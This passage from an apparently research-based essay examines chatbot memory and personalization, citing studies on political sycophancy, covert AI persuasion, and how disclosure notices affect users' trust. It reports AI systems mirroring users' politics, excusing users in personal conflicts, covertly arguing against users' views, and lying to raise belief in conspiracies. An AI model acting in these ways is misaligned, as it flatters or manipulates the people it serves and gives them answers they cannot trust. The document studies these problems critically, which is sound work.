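Article 38 doesn't apply to ChatGPT yet. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT counted as a very large online search engine and had until January 2027 to comply with the extra rules for such services. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that these rules apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU. It is still unclear whether they will also cover ordinary chats, in which ChatGPT may answer without searching the web.

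Article 38 fits some personalized answers better than others. If ChatGPT uses a remembered diet to search for restaurants and choose which to suggest, it does much the same job as a recommender system. If it uses a memory of the user's caution to advise against an index fund, without searching for anything, the comparison is weaker. Regulators would have to decide whether such written advice counts as a recommendation under the law.

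They would also have to decide whether OpenAI's existing settings are enough. Users have to start a new temporary chat each time they want an unpersonalized answer, which resembles the repeated choice that the Dutch court objected to. Memory, once turned off, stays off until the user turns it on again, which is closer to what the court ordered Meta to provide.

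## Personalization on contested topics

The fourth form of disclosure is to tell users that a topic is contested and that personalization may have affected the answer. Users need this disclosure most when the answer matches their own views. Someone who gets an answer on abortion that is slanted toward their side may simply think it is well argued.

### Three kinds of dispute

People disagree about abortion mostly because their values differ. Someone can know all the relevant medical facts and still have to weigh the moral status of a fetus against a woman's control over her own body.

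The dispute over the ketogenic diet, which replaces most carbohydrates with fat, is mainly about unsettled evidence. Many people lose weight on it in the short term, but researchers don't know how it affects the heart over decades. Better studies could settle that question, unlike the moral question of what a fetus is owed.

A contested topic is one on which informed people disagree, such as abortion or diet. The safety of the measles vaccine has become politically divisive, but it isn't contested in this sense because it is a settled fact. Large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism.

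A single question can mix all three. Whether schools should require the measles vaccine depends partly on how much someone values individual choice. It also depends on whether a requirement would raise vaccination rates in a particular town or provoke a backlash, which may be uncertain, and on the vaccine's safety, which is well established. A chatbot therefore has to classify each claim separately instead of classifying the whole topic.

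The kind of information the chatbot has about the user also matters. Eating very few carbohydrates can cause dangerously low blood sugar in someone who takes insulin, and people with severely weakened immune systems normally shouldn't have the measles vaccine because it contains live virus. Medical facts like these change what the right advice is. A user's political party or favourite diet podcast doesn't make a vaccine or a diet any safer, and the chatbot mostly learns from it what the user would like to hear.

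### Giving ChatGPT opposed political views

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested whether giving ChatGPT a user's political views affects its answers on other subjects. The researchers wrote four statements typical of Republican voters and four typical of Democrats, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They gave ChatGPT each set as either custom instructions or saved memories, without naming the party. They then asked eight questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from an account with no custom instructions or saved memories.

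When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT recommended better education with both sets of memories, but for different reasons. With the Republican memories, it recommended teaching national history and values to unite a divided country. With the Democratic ones, it recommended more money for schools in underserved areas and lessons in critical thinking to combat misinformation.

Custom instructions sometimes changed the recommendations too. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested securing borders and supporting church programmes if it had the Republican instructions, and universal education and action on climate change if it had the Democratic ones. But the answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone, and the choice of news stories showed no political pattern.

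The study was small and used GPT-4o, an older model. For most questions it had only one answer per version, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured what fraction of the different words in two answers appeared in both. The average was 0.24 or 0.25 for every pairing of a Republican version with a Democratic one, 0.23 for the two Republican versions, and 0.30 for the two Democratic ones. By this measure, shared politics made answers more alike only for the Democratic versions, whose answers were just as similar to those from the account with no stated views. The content of the answers is better evidence of personalization, since border security is an unusual suggestion for improving the world.

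The researchers also had trouble getting ChatGPT to save some of the views. It saved support for diversity programmes after one message. It hadn't saved opposition to them after 20, and it kept offering counterarguments until the researchers explicitly told it to remember. They had to do the same for concern about vaccination after ten messages. Resisting a user's doubts about vaccines is defensible if those doubts are mistaken. But the dispute over diversity programmes is largely about values, so treating the two sides differently looks like bias, though the order of the messages or chance could also explain the difference.

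### Six chatbots and one question about abortion

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran a much larger test, with 7,500 scripted conversations across six companies' systems. Each scripted user revealed randomly assigned politics through small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, the systems behaved very differently:

| System | What it did when asked about abortion |
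|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Took a position that matched the user's, whatever it was |
| Google's Gemma | Declined to take a position with anyone |
| Anthropic's Claude | Took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else |
| xAI's Grok | Agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |

All six systems adapted their answers to the user when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is due to policy rather than inability. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six took the same position with every user. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

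Timoneda's notation for a system's behaviour is π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *u*, *t*). It covers whether the system takes a position (*e*), which one (*s*), and what it implies in other ways, such as how it words a refusal (*τ*), given the user's politics *u* and the topic *t*. A system treats everyone alike if, for every *u*,

π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *u*, *t*) = π(*e*, *s*, *τ* | *t*)

Including *e* matters because a system can treat users unequally without slanting any of its answers. Claude, for example, didn't adjust its position to please the conservatives it answered, but a liberal who got no answer couldn't know that some conservatives had received one.

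The test shows that an answer can change to match a user's politics without the user asking for that. These users revealed their politics in the same conversation, so a stored memory might have a different effect.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested separately how a user's political group and stated opinion affect a model's answers. They gave 13 models 450 political dilemmas and scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Some prompts described the user as a member of a political group, some included an opinion, and some had both or neither. The models that shifted most in response to opinions weren't necessarily the ones that shifted most in response to group labels. A developer that trains its chatbot not to give in to users' opinions may therefore still have one that stereotypes users who state no opinion.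 The prompts also included an instruction not to mention the user's group, so an answer could shift without any visible sign of the reason.

### Agreement after two weeks of use

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead of scripted ones. The MIT and Penn State study appeared at the CHI conference in 2026. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave models each student's history, or a short memory profile made from it, and asked new questions.

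Ten questions described personal conflicts and asked whether the user had been in the wrong. All ten came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the writer was at fault. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the user in 30% of its answers. Memory profiles were associated with an increase of 45 percentage points in that share. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

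The full conversations had a 12-point effect on Gemini, much smaller than that of the profiles. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which may have mattered more than the facts in them. Even unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user made some models more agreeable. A source list would be little use here, because no single memory caused the change.

For politics, the researchers asked two models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten issues, such as immigration or taxes. Students rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well the explanations matched their views. Adding a student's history made no significant difference overall. But when the history let a model infer the student's politics very accurately, the match was a quarter to half a point closer than when the model could infer nothing. Students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses about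 their politics at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude's in 45%.

Jain and colleagues suggest that models could compare their answers with ones written without the history, and flag contested claims instead of mirroring the user. Their sample was small, and most of the models they tested are now old. The result for GPT-5.1 suggests developers can reduce the flattery, although the researchers didn't test that model on politics.

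### How much does tailored persuasion matter?

The experiments suggest that tailoring makes political arguments slightly more persuasive. If the effect were much larger, contested topics would need stronger protection than a flag.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of bringing people closer to its side were 81% higher than a human opponent's. It was therefore more persuasive in 64% of the cases where the two differed (1.81 ÷ 2.81 ≈ 0.64).

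To measure the effect of personalization, though, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without the information. The original article reported a significant difference, but it contained a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) puts the increase in odds at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%. By the same arithmetic, the personalized version would be more persuasive in about 60% of cases where the two differed, but the true figure could be from 49% to 69%.

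Much larger experiments, in which 76,977 people talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, found only small effects of personalization, and information seems to matter more. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, and traced this advantage to how quickly it could supply large amounts of information. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. On this evidence, memory that changes which facts a chatbot presents should worry us more than memory that adapts its style to the user's personality.

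Small effects could still matter across a large electorate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) used a simulation to estimate that matching political ads to people's personalities would win over about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. That estimate relies on people's own ratings of how persuasive the ads were.

All of these experiments presented the argument to participants directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that had to arise naturally in conversation. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began quietly arguing against the participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation made it possible. Other participants used an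 unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Change on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

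The 1-point change was not statistically significant, but the change on the three-question scale was. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings to raise it. People whose earlier chats offered more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded.

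The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and was less willing to keep using it. But the researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained, and a company could push harder or slant the sources its chatbot searches.

The experiment is reassuring about secret campaigns but less informative about ordinary memory, which tends to pull answers towards the user's view rather than away from it. Answers that lean towards the user's view may not make people more extreme. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots told to strengthen people's views failed, while those told to weaken them succeeded.

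But an agreeable answer can do harm without changing anyone's mind. If a good counterargument would have led someone to change their view, a chatbot that leaves it out prevents that change. The 21-point shift shows that people do reconsider when a chatbot argues with them at length. An experiment that measures only changes in opinion would record no effect from leaving the argument out.

### Do warnings help?

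Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested a warning on political ads. They chose people who were either very open or not at all open to new experiences, and showed them Facebook ads in a style that did or didn't suit that trait. Before some of the matching ads, a popup appeared. In the second and third studies it said the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably psychological microtargeting. Participants rated how persuasive each ad was, from 1 to 5:

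| Study | Participants | Untargeted ads | Targeted, with warning | Targeted, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

The warning lowered the ratings slightly in each study, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last one. Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had practically no effect. That may be a little too strong, because they treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as equivalent to zero, while the advantage from targeting was only 0.15 to 0.22 points. By that standard, a warning could remove more than half the advantage and still count as having no effect. The best estimates are that it removed roughly an eighth to a third of the advantage.

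The wording may have been part of the problem. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people took the warning as confirmation that the ad suited them. The popup also didn't show what an untargeted version would have said, so readers couldn't tell what to correct for.

Labels about who wrote a message don't seem to do better. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels made policy messages no less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels.

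However, a chatbot's flag should let users know that something is missing from an answer so they can ask for it. It shouldn't aim to make them resist the answer, which they requested and which may be right. None of these experiments let people ask for what was missing.

### Four policies

A developer could deal with contested topics in four ways.

The strictest approach is to answer without using any personal information. Everyone then gets the same arguments, apart from random variation, so users can discuss them with each other and outsiders can check them for bias.

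A second policy allows personal information to change only the form of an answer. An explanation of abortion law, for example, should use different vocabulary for a teenager than for a lawyer so that both can understand it. But it is hard to change the form without changing the substance. ChatGPT's two arguments for better schools ended with the same recommendation, but they could still give readers different ideas about what is wrong with the country.

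Alternatively, the chatbot could personalize the substance of its answer and tell the user it has done so. This keeps the benefits of tailoring and lets the user take it into account. For example, the chatbot could skip the basics for someone who has campaigned on an issue for years and say that it has, so the user can ask for them if needed.

Finally, the chatbot could personalize freely, but only on request. A Catholic who asks what her church's teaching implies about a new law wants an answer from within that tradition, and she knows she is getting one. Refusing her would be patronizing. But the request should concern the question at hand. A user can easily forget a year-old instruction to "keep my politics in mind", and its effects are then as hard to see as those of a trait the chatbot inferred.

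The strict policy works well for a general question such as whether abortion should be legal, with tailored arguments available on request. A flag is a poor substitute, because a chatbot that can detect that a memory has slanted its answer can usually remove the slant. But if a user asks what abortion law allows, the answer depends on where they live. The chatbot should then use their location and tell them which one it used, so that a user who has moved can correct it.

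The strict policy could be dangerous for someone who takes insulin and asks about the ketogenic diet. A chatbot that ignored the user's insulin use, or personalized only its tone, would leave out the most important warning. Here it is best to personalize the answer and flag that it was personalized. But the user's enthusiasm for the diet shouldn't affect how the chatbot describes the evidence, and the warning about insulin should stay even if the user asks only for the case in favour.

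No policy should let a user's opinions change the facts an AI gives about vaccine safety. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* why users can't be left to separate true claims from false ones themselves. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced the harm.

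A chatbot can still personalize its answers in many ways. It can start with the vaccine ingredient that worries a parent, or advise someone with a weakened immune system to see a doctor before getting vaccinated. It can also tell a student preparing for a debate what anti-vaccine campaigners say, as long as it presents these as their claims and not as the truth.

### Who decides that a topic is contested?

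At present, developers mostly decide how their models handle contested topics, through documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Timoneda notes that companies add further instructions and filters and disclose only part of the process. Companies may also have their own interests in these topics. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic partly because people in the AI industry have promoted it as a response to lost jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a nonprofit that has studied basic income.

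OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for even-handedness. According to Timoneda, OpenAI uses about 500 prompts, each in five versions with different political slants, and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic gives its model pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions and compares the responses. These tests vary the wording of the question but not the information the model has about the person asking, and each prompt is a single message. A chatbot could pass both tests and still answer users differently based on stored information about their politics.

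A model's behavior can also differ from its developer's rules. The 2025 Model Spec allowed models to set objectivity aside only in response to an explicit request, which amounts to the fourth policy. But in Timoneda's test, GPT matched every scripted user's view on abortion, even though the users had asked for a direct answer and not for one that agreed with them.

Public opinion is a bad guide to which topics are contested, because it would put vaccine safety on the list. For questions of evidence, a developer could better rely on experts, through systematic reviews and professional bodies, and update its judgements as they do. But there are no experts on how to weigh a fetus against a woman's freedom. For disputes about values, the developer has to ask whether people who accept the same facts still disagree. It should publish its judgements so that outsiders can object to them and test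 whether the chatbot follows them. The tests would need repeating, since Timoneda found that Grok agreed with liberals on abortion in one version but not in a later one.

If the list of contested topics is too long, flags create false balance. A note saying that "informed people disagree" under an answer about vaccines and autism would mislead users more than no note. If the list is too short, users may take an unflagged answer as settled or impartial when the system has only failed to recognize the topic as contested. The question "What are the three biggest problems in the world?" doesn't mention politics, but in Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's test, climate change came first with the Democratic memories and environmental damage came third with the Republican ones.

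A developer can reduce this risk by flagging tailored answers that differ from the default, instead of relying on a list of topics. Users would see few flags. Velez and colleagues cite figures from September 2026 showing that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has 500 conversations a year would have about 29 that touch on these subjects, and personalization would materially change the answers in only some of them.

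### A good flag and a bad one

Suppose someone who takes insulin asks whether to try the ketogenic diet. A good flag might read:

> I'm more cautious about this diet than I usually am because you take insulin, and eating very few carbohydrates could make your blood sugar drop too low. Researchers still don't know how the diet affects anyone's heart over decades.

The user can see which fact the chatbot used and how it changed the advice, and can correct it if they have stopped taking insulin. The second sentence keeps the general uncertainty separate from the personal risk. A bad flag might read:

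> This is a controversial topic and opinions differ. This answer may have been tailored to you.

That could appear under almost any answer. Under an answer about the diet, it would hide a medical warning behind a remark about opinions, and under one about vaccines and autism, it would suggest that the facts are in doubt. Like the popup on the political ads, it also gives the user nothing to correct.

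## Whether disclosure helps users trust answers the right amount

A notice that mentions the user's insulin gives them something to check, but it can also frighten people away from good advice or reassure them about bad advice. Recent experiments have measured how personalization, transparency and explanations affect people's trust in AI, but none directly tests whether disclosing personalization improves decisions.

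### Trust and reliance

Engineers and psychologists studied trust in autopilots and other automated systems long before chatbots existed. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in an uncertain situation where they could come to harm. Reliance is an act, such as taking the agent's advice, and it can occur without trust, as when a driver follows a satnav she distrusts because she is lost. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for people to understand completely, as chatbots are for almost everyone.

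Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting its correct advice. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) defines calibrated trust in automated driving as trust that matches how well the system performs.

Users need to judge individual answers as well as a chatbot's overall accuracy. If a user knows that a chatbot is right 70% of the time but can't tell which answers are wrong, her trust is correct on average, but she will still accept bad advice and reject good advice. A disclosure could help her decide which answers to trust more.

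Measuring how much people feel they trust a chatbot is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which chatbots asked for charitable donations in different styles. The style changed people's trust and empathy, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one user called it "necessary" for a chatbot to show how memory influenced its answers, because this would make the "black box" less worrying. Relieving that worry is worthwhile, but less worried users might also check the chatbot's answers less.

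### What average trust can hide

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 personalized answers to two-option questions, and 70 are right. A user decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| | Right answers accepted, out of 70 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | Correct decisions, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 63 | 24 | 63 + 6 = 69 |
| Notice A | 49 | 18 | 49 + 12 = 61 |
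| Notice B | 60 | 12 | 60 + 18 = 78 |

Notice A says only that the chatbot personalized the answer. It makes users warier of all answers, so they accept both right and wrong ones 20 percentage points less often. Notice B lists the personal details used in each answer, and users catch many of the answers based on details that are outdated or wrong.

Both notices reduce the number of answers that users accept, from 87 to 67 with Notice A and to 72 with Notice B. But users make eight fewer correct decisions with Notice A and nine more with Notice B. A company that tracked only average acceptance would miss this difference because the two notices have similar effects on acceptance. Tracking only overreliance would also be misleading, because both notices reduce it.

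If *a* is the share of right answers that users accept and *b* is the share of wrong ones, then

correct decisions = 70*a* + 30(1 − *b*)

When a notice lowers both shares by the same amount *d*, users lose 70*d* correct decisions and gain 30*d*, a net loss of 40*d*. When *d* is 0.2, the net loss is eight, as in the table. If the chatbot were right only 30 times out of 100, the same notice would lead users to make eight more correct decisions.

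A rise in trust is just as hard to interpret. Users who accepted all 100 answers would make 70 correct decisions, one more than with no disclosure, even though they were no better at spotting mistakes.

The two kinds of error may also differ in how much harm they do. With Notice A, users accept six fewer wrong answers but reject 14 more right ones. The notice is worth having if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (14 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3). That could easily be true of drug doses, but probably not of film recommendations.

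### Five days with a personalized chatbot

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues tested whether personalization itself leads people to rely on AI too much. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about their relationships. One group's chatbot kept no memory between sessions, another's received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the third's received a profile written from a long survey about the person's life, personality and values. The researchers told the personalized chatbots to tailor nearly everything they said, but not to reveal that they had this information.

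Participants still noticed the personalization. On a seven-point scale, the memory group rated their chatbot 0.80 points more personalized than the unpersonalized group did, and the survey group rated theirs 0.94 points higher. This is some evidence against the premise that users mistake tailored answers for generic ones. But sensing that a chatbot's answers are tailored to you over five days of intimate conversation is easier than noticing that it left an option off a list because of one remembered fact.

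After the last session, participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, half of which the researchers considered impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. Each valid use was supposed to earn ten cents, with a $2 bonus if every use on the list was valid, so copying a bad suggestion seemed to cost money.

Personalization had no detectable effect on overreliance. Compared with the unpersonalized group, the memory group accepted 0.12 more impossible suggestions on average and the survey group 0.17 more, but neither difference was statistically significant. The memory group also accepted 0.48 more plausible suggestions. That difference was significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis with no correction for the number of tests. Memory might have made people more willing to take good suggestions, or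 slightly more willing to take any suggestion, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

The test also had weaknesses. One of the "impossible" uses for a paperclip was replacing a compass needle, which a magnetized steel paperclip can do. More importantly, everyone saw the same prewritten suggestions, so the test measured whether trust from the personalized conversations carried over to an unrelated task. People might respond differently to bad advice that fits what the chatbot knows about them.

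Participants' willingness to follow the relationship advice is harder to interpret. After the first session, both personalized groups reported being less willing to act on it than the unpersonalized group, by 0.34 and 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know users too soon may feel intrusive, but the memory group's chatbot had no memories to use on the first day. They also acknowledge that the difference may have come from the instructions they gave the personalized models.

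All three groups rated their chatbot as more competent with each session, although the researchers never told them whether its advice was good. Familiarity alone can apparently raise trust. We can't tell from this study whether disclosure would have limited that trust, because the researchers didn't tell participants which version they had until the study ended.

### An assistant that mentions the user's background

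Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, tested an assistant that disclosed its tailoring. They asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants said whether they would approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

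All four versions of the assistant made the same arguments. The tailored versions told participants that explanations would be based on their background, such as nursing or gardening, and used analogies from it. The warm versions added greetings, praise and emojis.

| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
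|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, not tailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring made the neutral assistant significantly less persuasive, while the assistant that was both warm and tailored did not differ significantly from the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that tailoring or praise on its own may have made people suspect that the assistant was trying to persuade them. They also suggest that tailoring may have diluted the arguments, because the analogies added about 21 words per answer but no information about the budget.

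The study does not establish that disclosing personalization makes people more careful, because only the tailored groups were told about the personalization, and the other groups received neither the tailoring nor the announcement. Before the study began, the researchers told participants in the tailored groups that the assistant would use their occupation, field of study and hobbies. The assistant then repeated this in its answers. The difference could therefore come from the analogies, the announcement, or both. Separating them would require a group that received the analogies without being told why.

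The study detected no effect on reliance, measured by whether people changed their decision. But only about 70 people in each group had initially approved the budget, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect. For the two neutral versions, the data are compatible with tailoring having done anything from lowering the switching rate by 22 percentage points to raising it by 10.

The results also cannot show whether people trusted the assistant the right amount, because the fictional budget had no correct answer. They do show again that trust and reliance can diverge, since people who said they knew more about AI gave the assistant lower ratings for being honest and unbiased but were more likely to follow it.

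### A display that raised trust

In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before talking to it, 42 of them saw a circular chart of its likely traits, such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy, which software had estimated from the model's activations. Like a dashboard of inferred user traits, the chart showed ordinary people information from inside a model, though it described the chatbot rather than the user.

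After the conversation, people who saw the chart rated their trust in their chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for those who didn't (p = 0.042). This result is fragile because it was the only significant difference in ten comparisons of the groups' survey answers, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how much their trust had changed since before the conversation.

There was no sign that the chart improved people's understanding. Those who saw it were no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior, revised their instructions about as often, and ended up with similar chatbots. They still rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness.

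Before the conversation, all participants predicted their chatbot's traits. On average, they expected it to be more honest and less sycophantic than the software estimated, although the way the researchers converted the ratings may have exaggerated this gap. The chart therefore mostly showed people that their chatbot was worse than they had expected, and those who took it seriously should have trusted the chatbot less. At least one participant did learn from the chart. After asking for honesty, they saw that the chatbot didn't prioritize it, and then caught the chatbot giving false information.

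The "why?" link in the Rijksmuseum recommender did the reverse, improving understanding without significantly raising trust, which is a better result for users.

### When explanations make reliance worse

Source lists and sentences such as "I suggested this because you row" both explain an answer, and explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) summarizes controlled experiments in which explanations increased reliance without improving decisions. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when they barely support the claim. Similarly, a note that ChatGPT remembers a user's rowing could increase the user's trust in its advice on back pain. The note would be true and sound relevant, but it wouldn't make the advice any more likely to be right.

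The effect of an explanation also depends on how much someone trusts the system already. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems in the same way:

1. They chose an answer on their own.
2. They saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could change their mind.
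3. They learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then varied what the AI said according to how much each person trusted it. When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer, which reduced underreliance. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved the accuracy of people's final decisions by 8% to 20%. Always giving supporting reasons worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate.

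Getting people to stop and think can also help. When trust was high, making participants wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced overreliance. Showing "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds to people with low trust achieved little. Biswas and Lin note that techniques that force people to think require effort from them, and a chatbot user with a quick question might not put up with a ten-second wait.

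Disclosing personalization can support an answer or raise doubts about it. "I suggested trains because you dislike flying" gives a reason to accept the suggestion. Adding "I'd usually have included flights" tells the user what else was possible, much as a counter-explanation does.

That comparison is only suggestive, though. The counter-explanations gave reasons to doubt the AI's answer, whereas the usual answer may be worse than the personalized one. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, which rarely happens with a chatbot. And the timing of the AI's interventions depended on people repeatedly reporting their trust. The researchers couldn't reliably predict high and low trust from behavior alone.

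### A trial that could settle the question

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly varied whether users were told that a chatbot had personalized its answers and then checked whether they accepted the right answers and rejected the wrong ones. The experiments with notices on ads measured how persuasive or appealing the ads were, so they don't show whether disclosure helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.

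Chat records can't establish whether users trust answers the right amount. Biswas and Lin analysed 368,644 replies to claims or recommendations from AI assistants and found that users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. The transcripts don't show whether those users were right to object, or what users who didn't object went on to do.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) is the best model for such a trial. In it, 199 people answered six factual questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, chosen at random, so it told some people dolphins, which is correct, and others Asian elephants. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Because the researchers knew which answers were wrong,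 they could measure overreliance and underreliance separately. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly. Some people always checked and others never did, so even a good notice may do nothing for some users.

To adapt this design to personalization, researchers would need questions whose right answer depends on the user but can still be calculated. Phone contracts are one example. Suppose Plan X costs £10 a month for 5 GB of data plus £2 for each extra gigabyte, and Plan Y costs £18 with no limit. Someone who uses 12 GB would pay £24 on Plan X, so Plan Y is better. If the chatbot has an old note that she uses 4 GB, it will wrongly recommend Plan X.

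Participants would first tell the chatbot ordinary facts about themselves, which it would store. A few weeks later, a separate survey would ask for the same facts, so that the researchers knew what was currently true. Each participant would then make 12 choices with the chatbot's help and keep some of the money that a good choice saved. The tailored answer would be right for six of the choices. For the other six, the chatbot would use an outdated or false fact, or give weight to an irrelevant preference.

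The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of five groups:

| Group | Answer | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default | None |
| 2 | Tailored | None |
| 3 | Tailored | "Personalized for you" |
| 4 | Tailored | "Source: your note that you use 4 GB a month" |
| 5 | Tailored | "I chose Plan X because you use 4 GB a month. I usually recommend Plan Y." |

Groups 2 to 5 would receive the same answers, so any difference between them would come from the notice. The flood barrier study lacked this comparison. Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show the effect of the tailoring.

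The main outcomes would be what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers participants accepted, and how many correct decisions they made. Participants would also estimate how likely each answer was to be right. If their trust is calibrated, about 80% of the answers they rate as 80% likely should be right. General questions about trust could come at the end, as a secondary measure.

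Asking people for their own choice before they see the answer would show when the chatbot changed their minds. But choosing first could itself make them more careful, so the researchers should ask only a random half of each group to do it.

The trial would need about 450 people per group, or 2,250 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a notice that lowered the share of wrong answers people accept from 80% to 75%. This assumes that each person's responses to the six wrong answers are moderately similar (a correlation of 0.3). The trial should also run for several weeks, since people may read the first few notices and ignore the rest.

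Even then, the trial would test notices under favourable conditions, because the researchers would know which fact had shaped each answer. If a chatbot's notice were only a guess at what shaped the answer, it could name a fact that had played no part. The user might check that fact, find it correct and trust a bad answer more.

The trial would also make half of the tailored answers wrong, far more than a good chatbot should, so researchers would need to combine the trial's acceptance rates with a realistic error rate. In the invented example, Notice B raised the number of correct decisions from 69 to 78 when the chatbot was right 70% of the time. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and users accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, Notice B would lower the number from 86.5 to about 84.4, because there would be few wrong answers to catch and the notice would still lead users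 to reject some right ones. The break-even accuracy is about 90%, so the same notice could help users of a chatbot that often misapplies their personal information and slightly harm users of one that rarely does.
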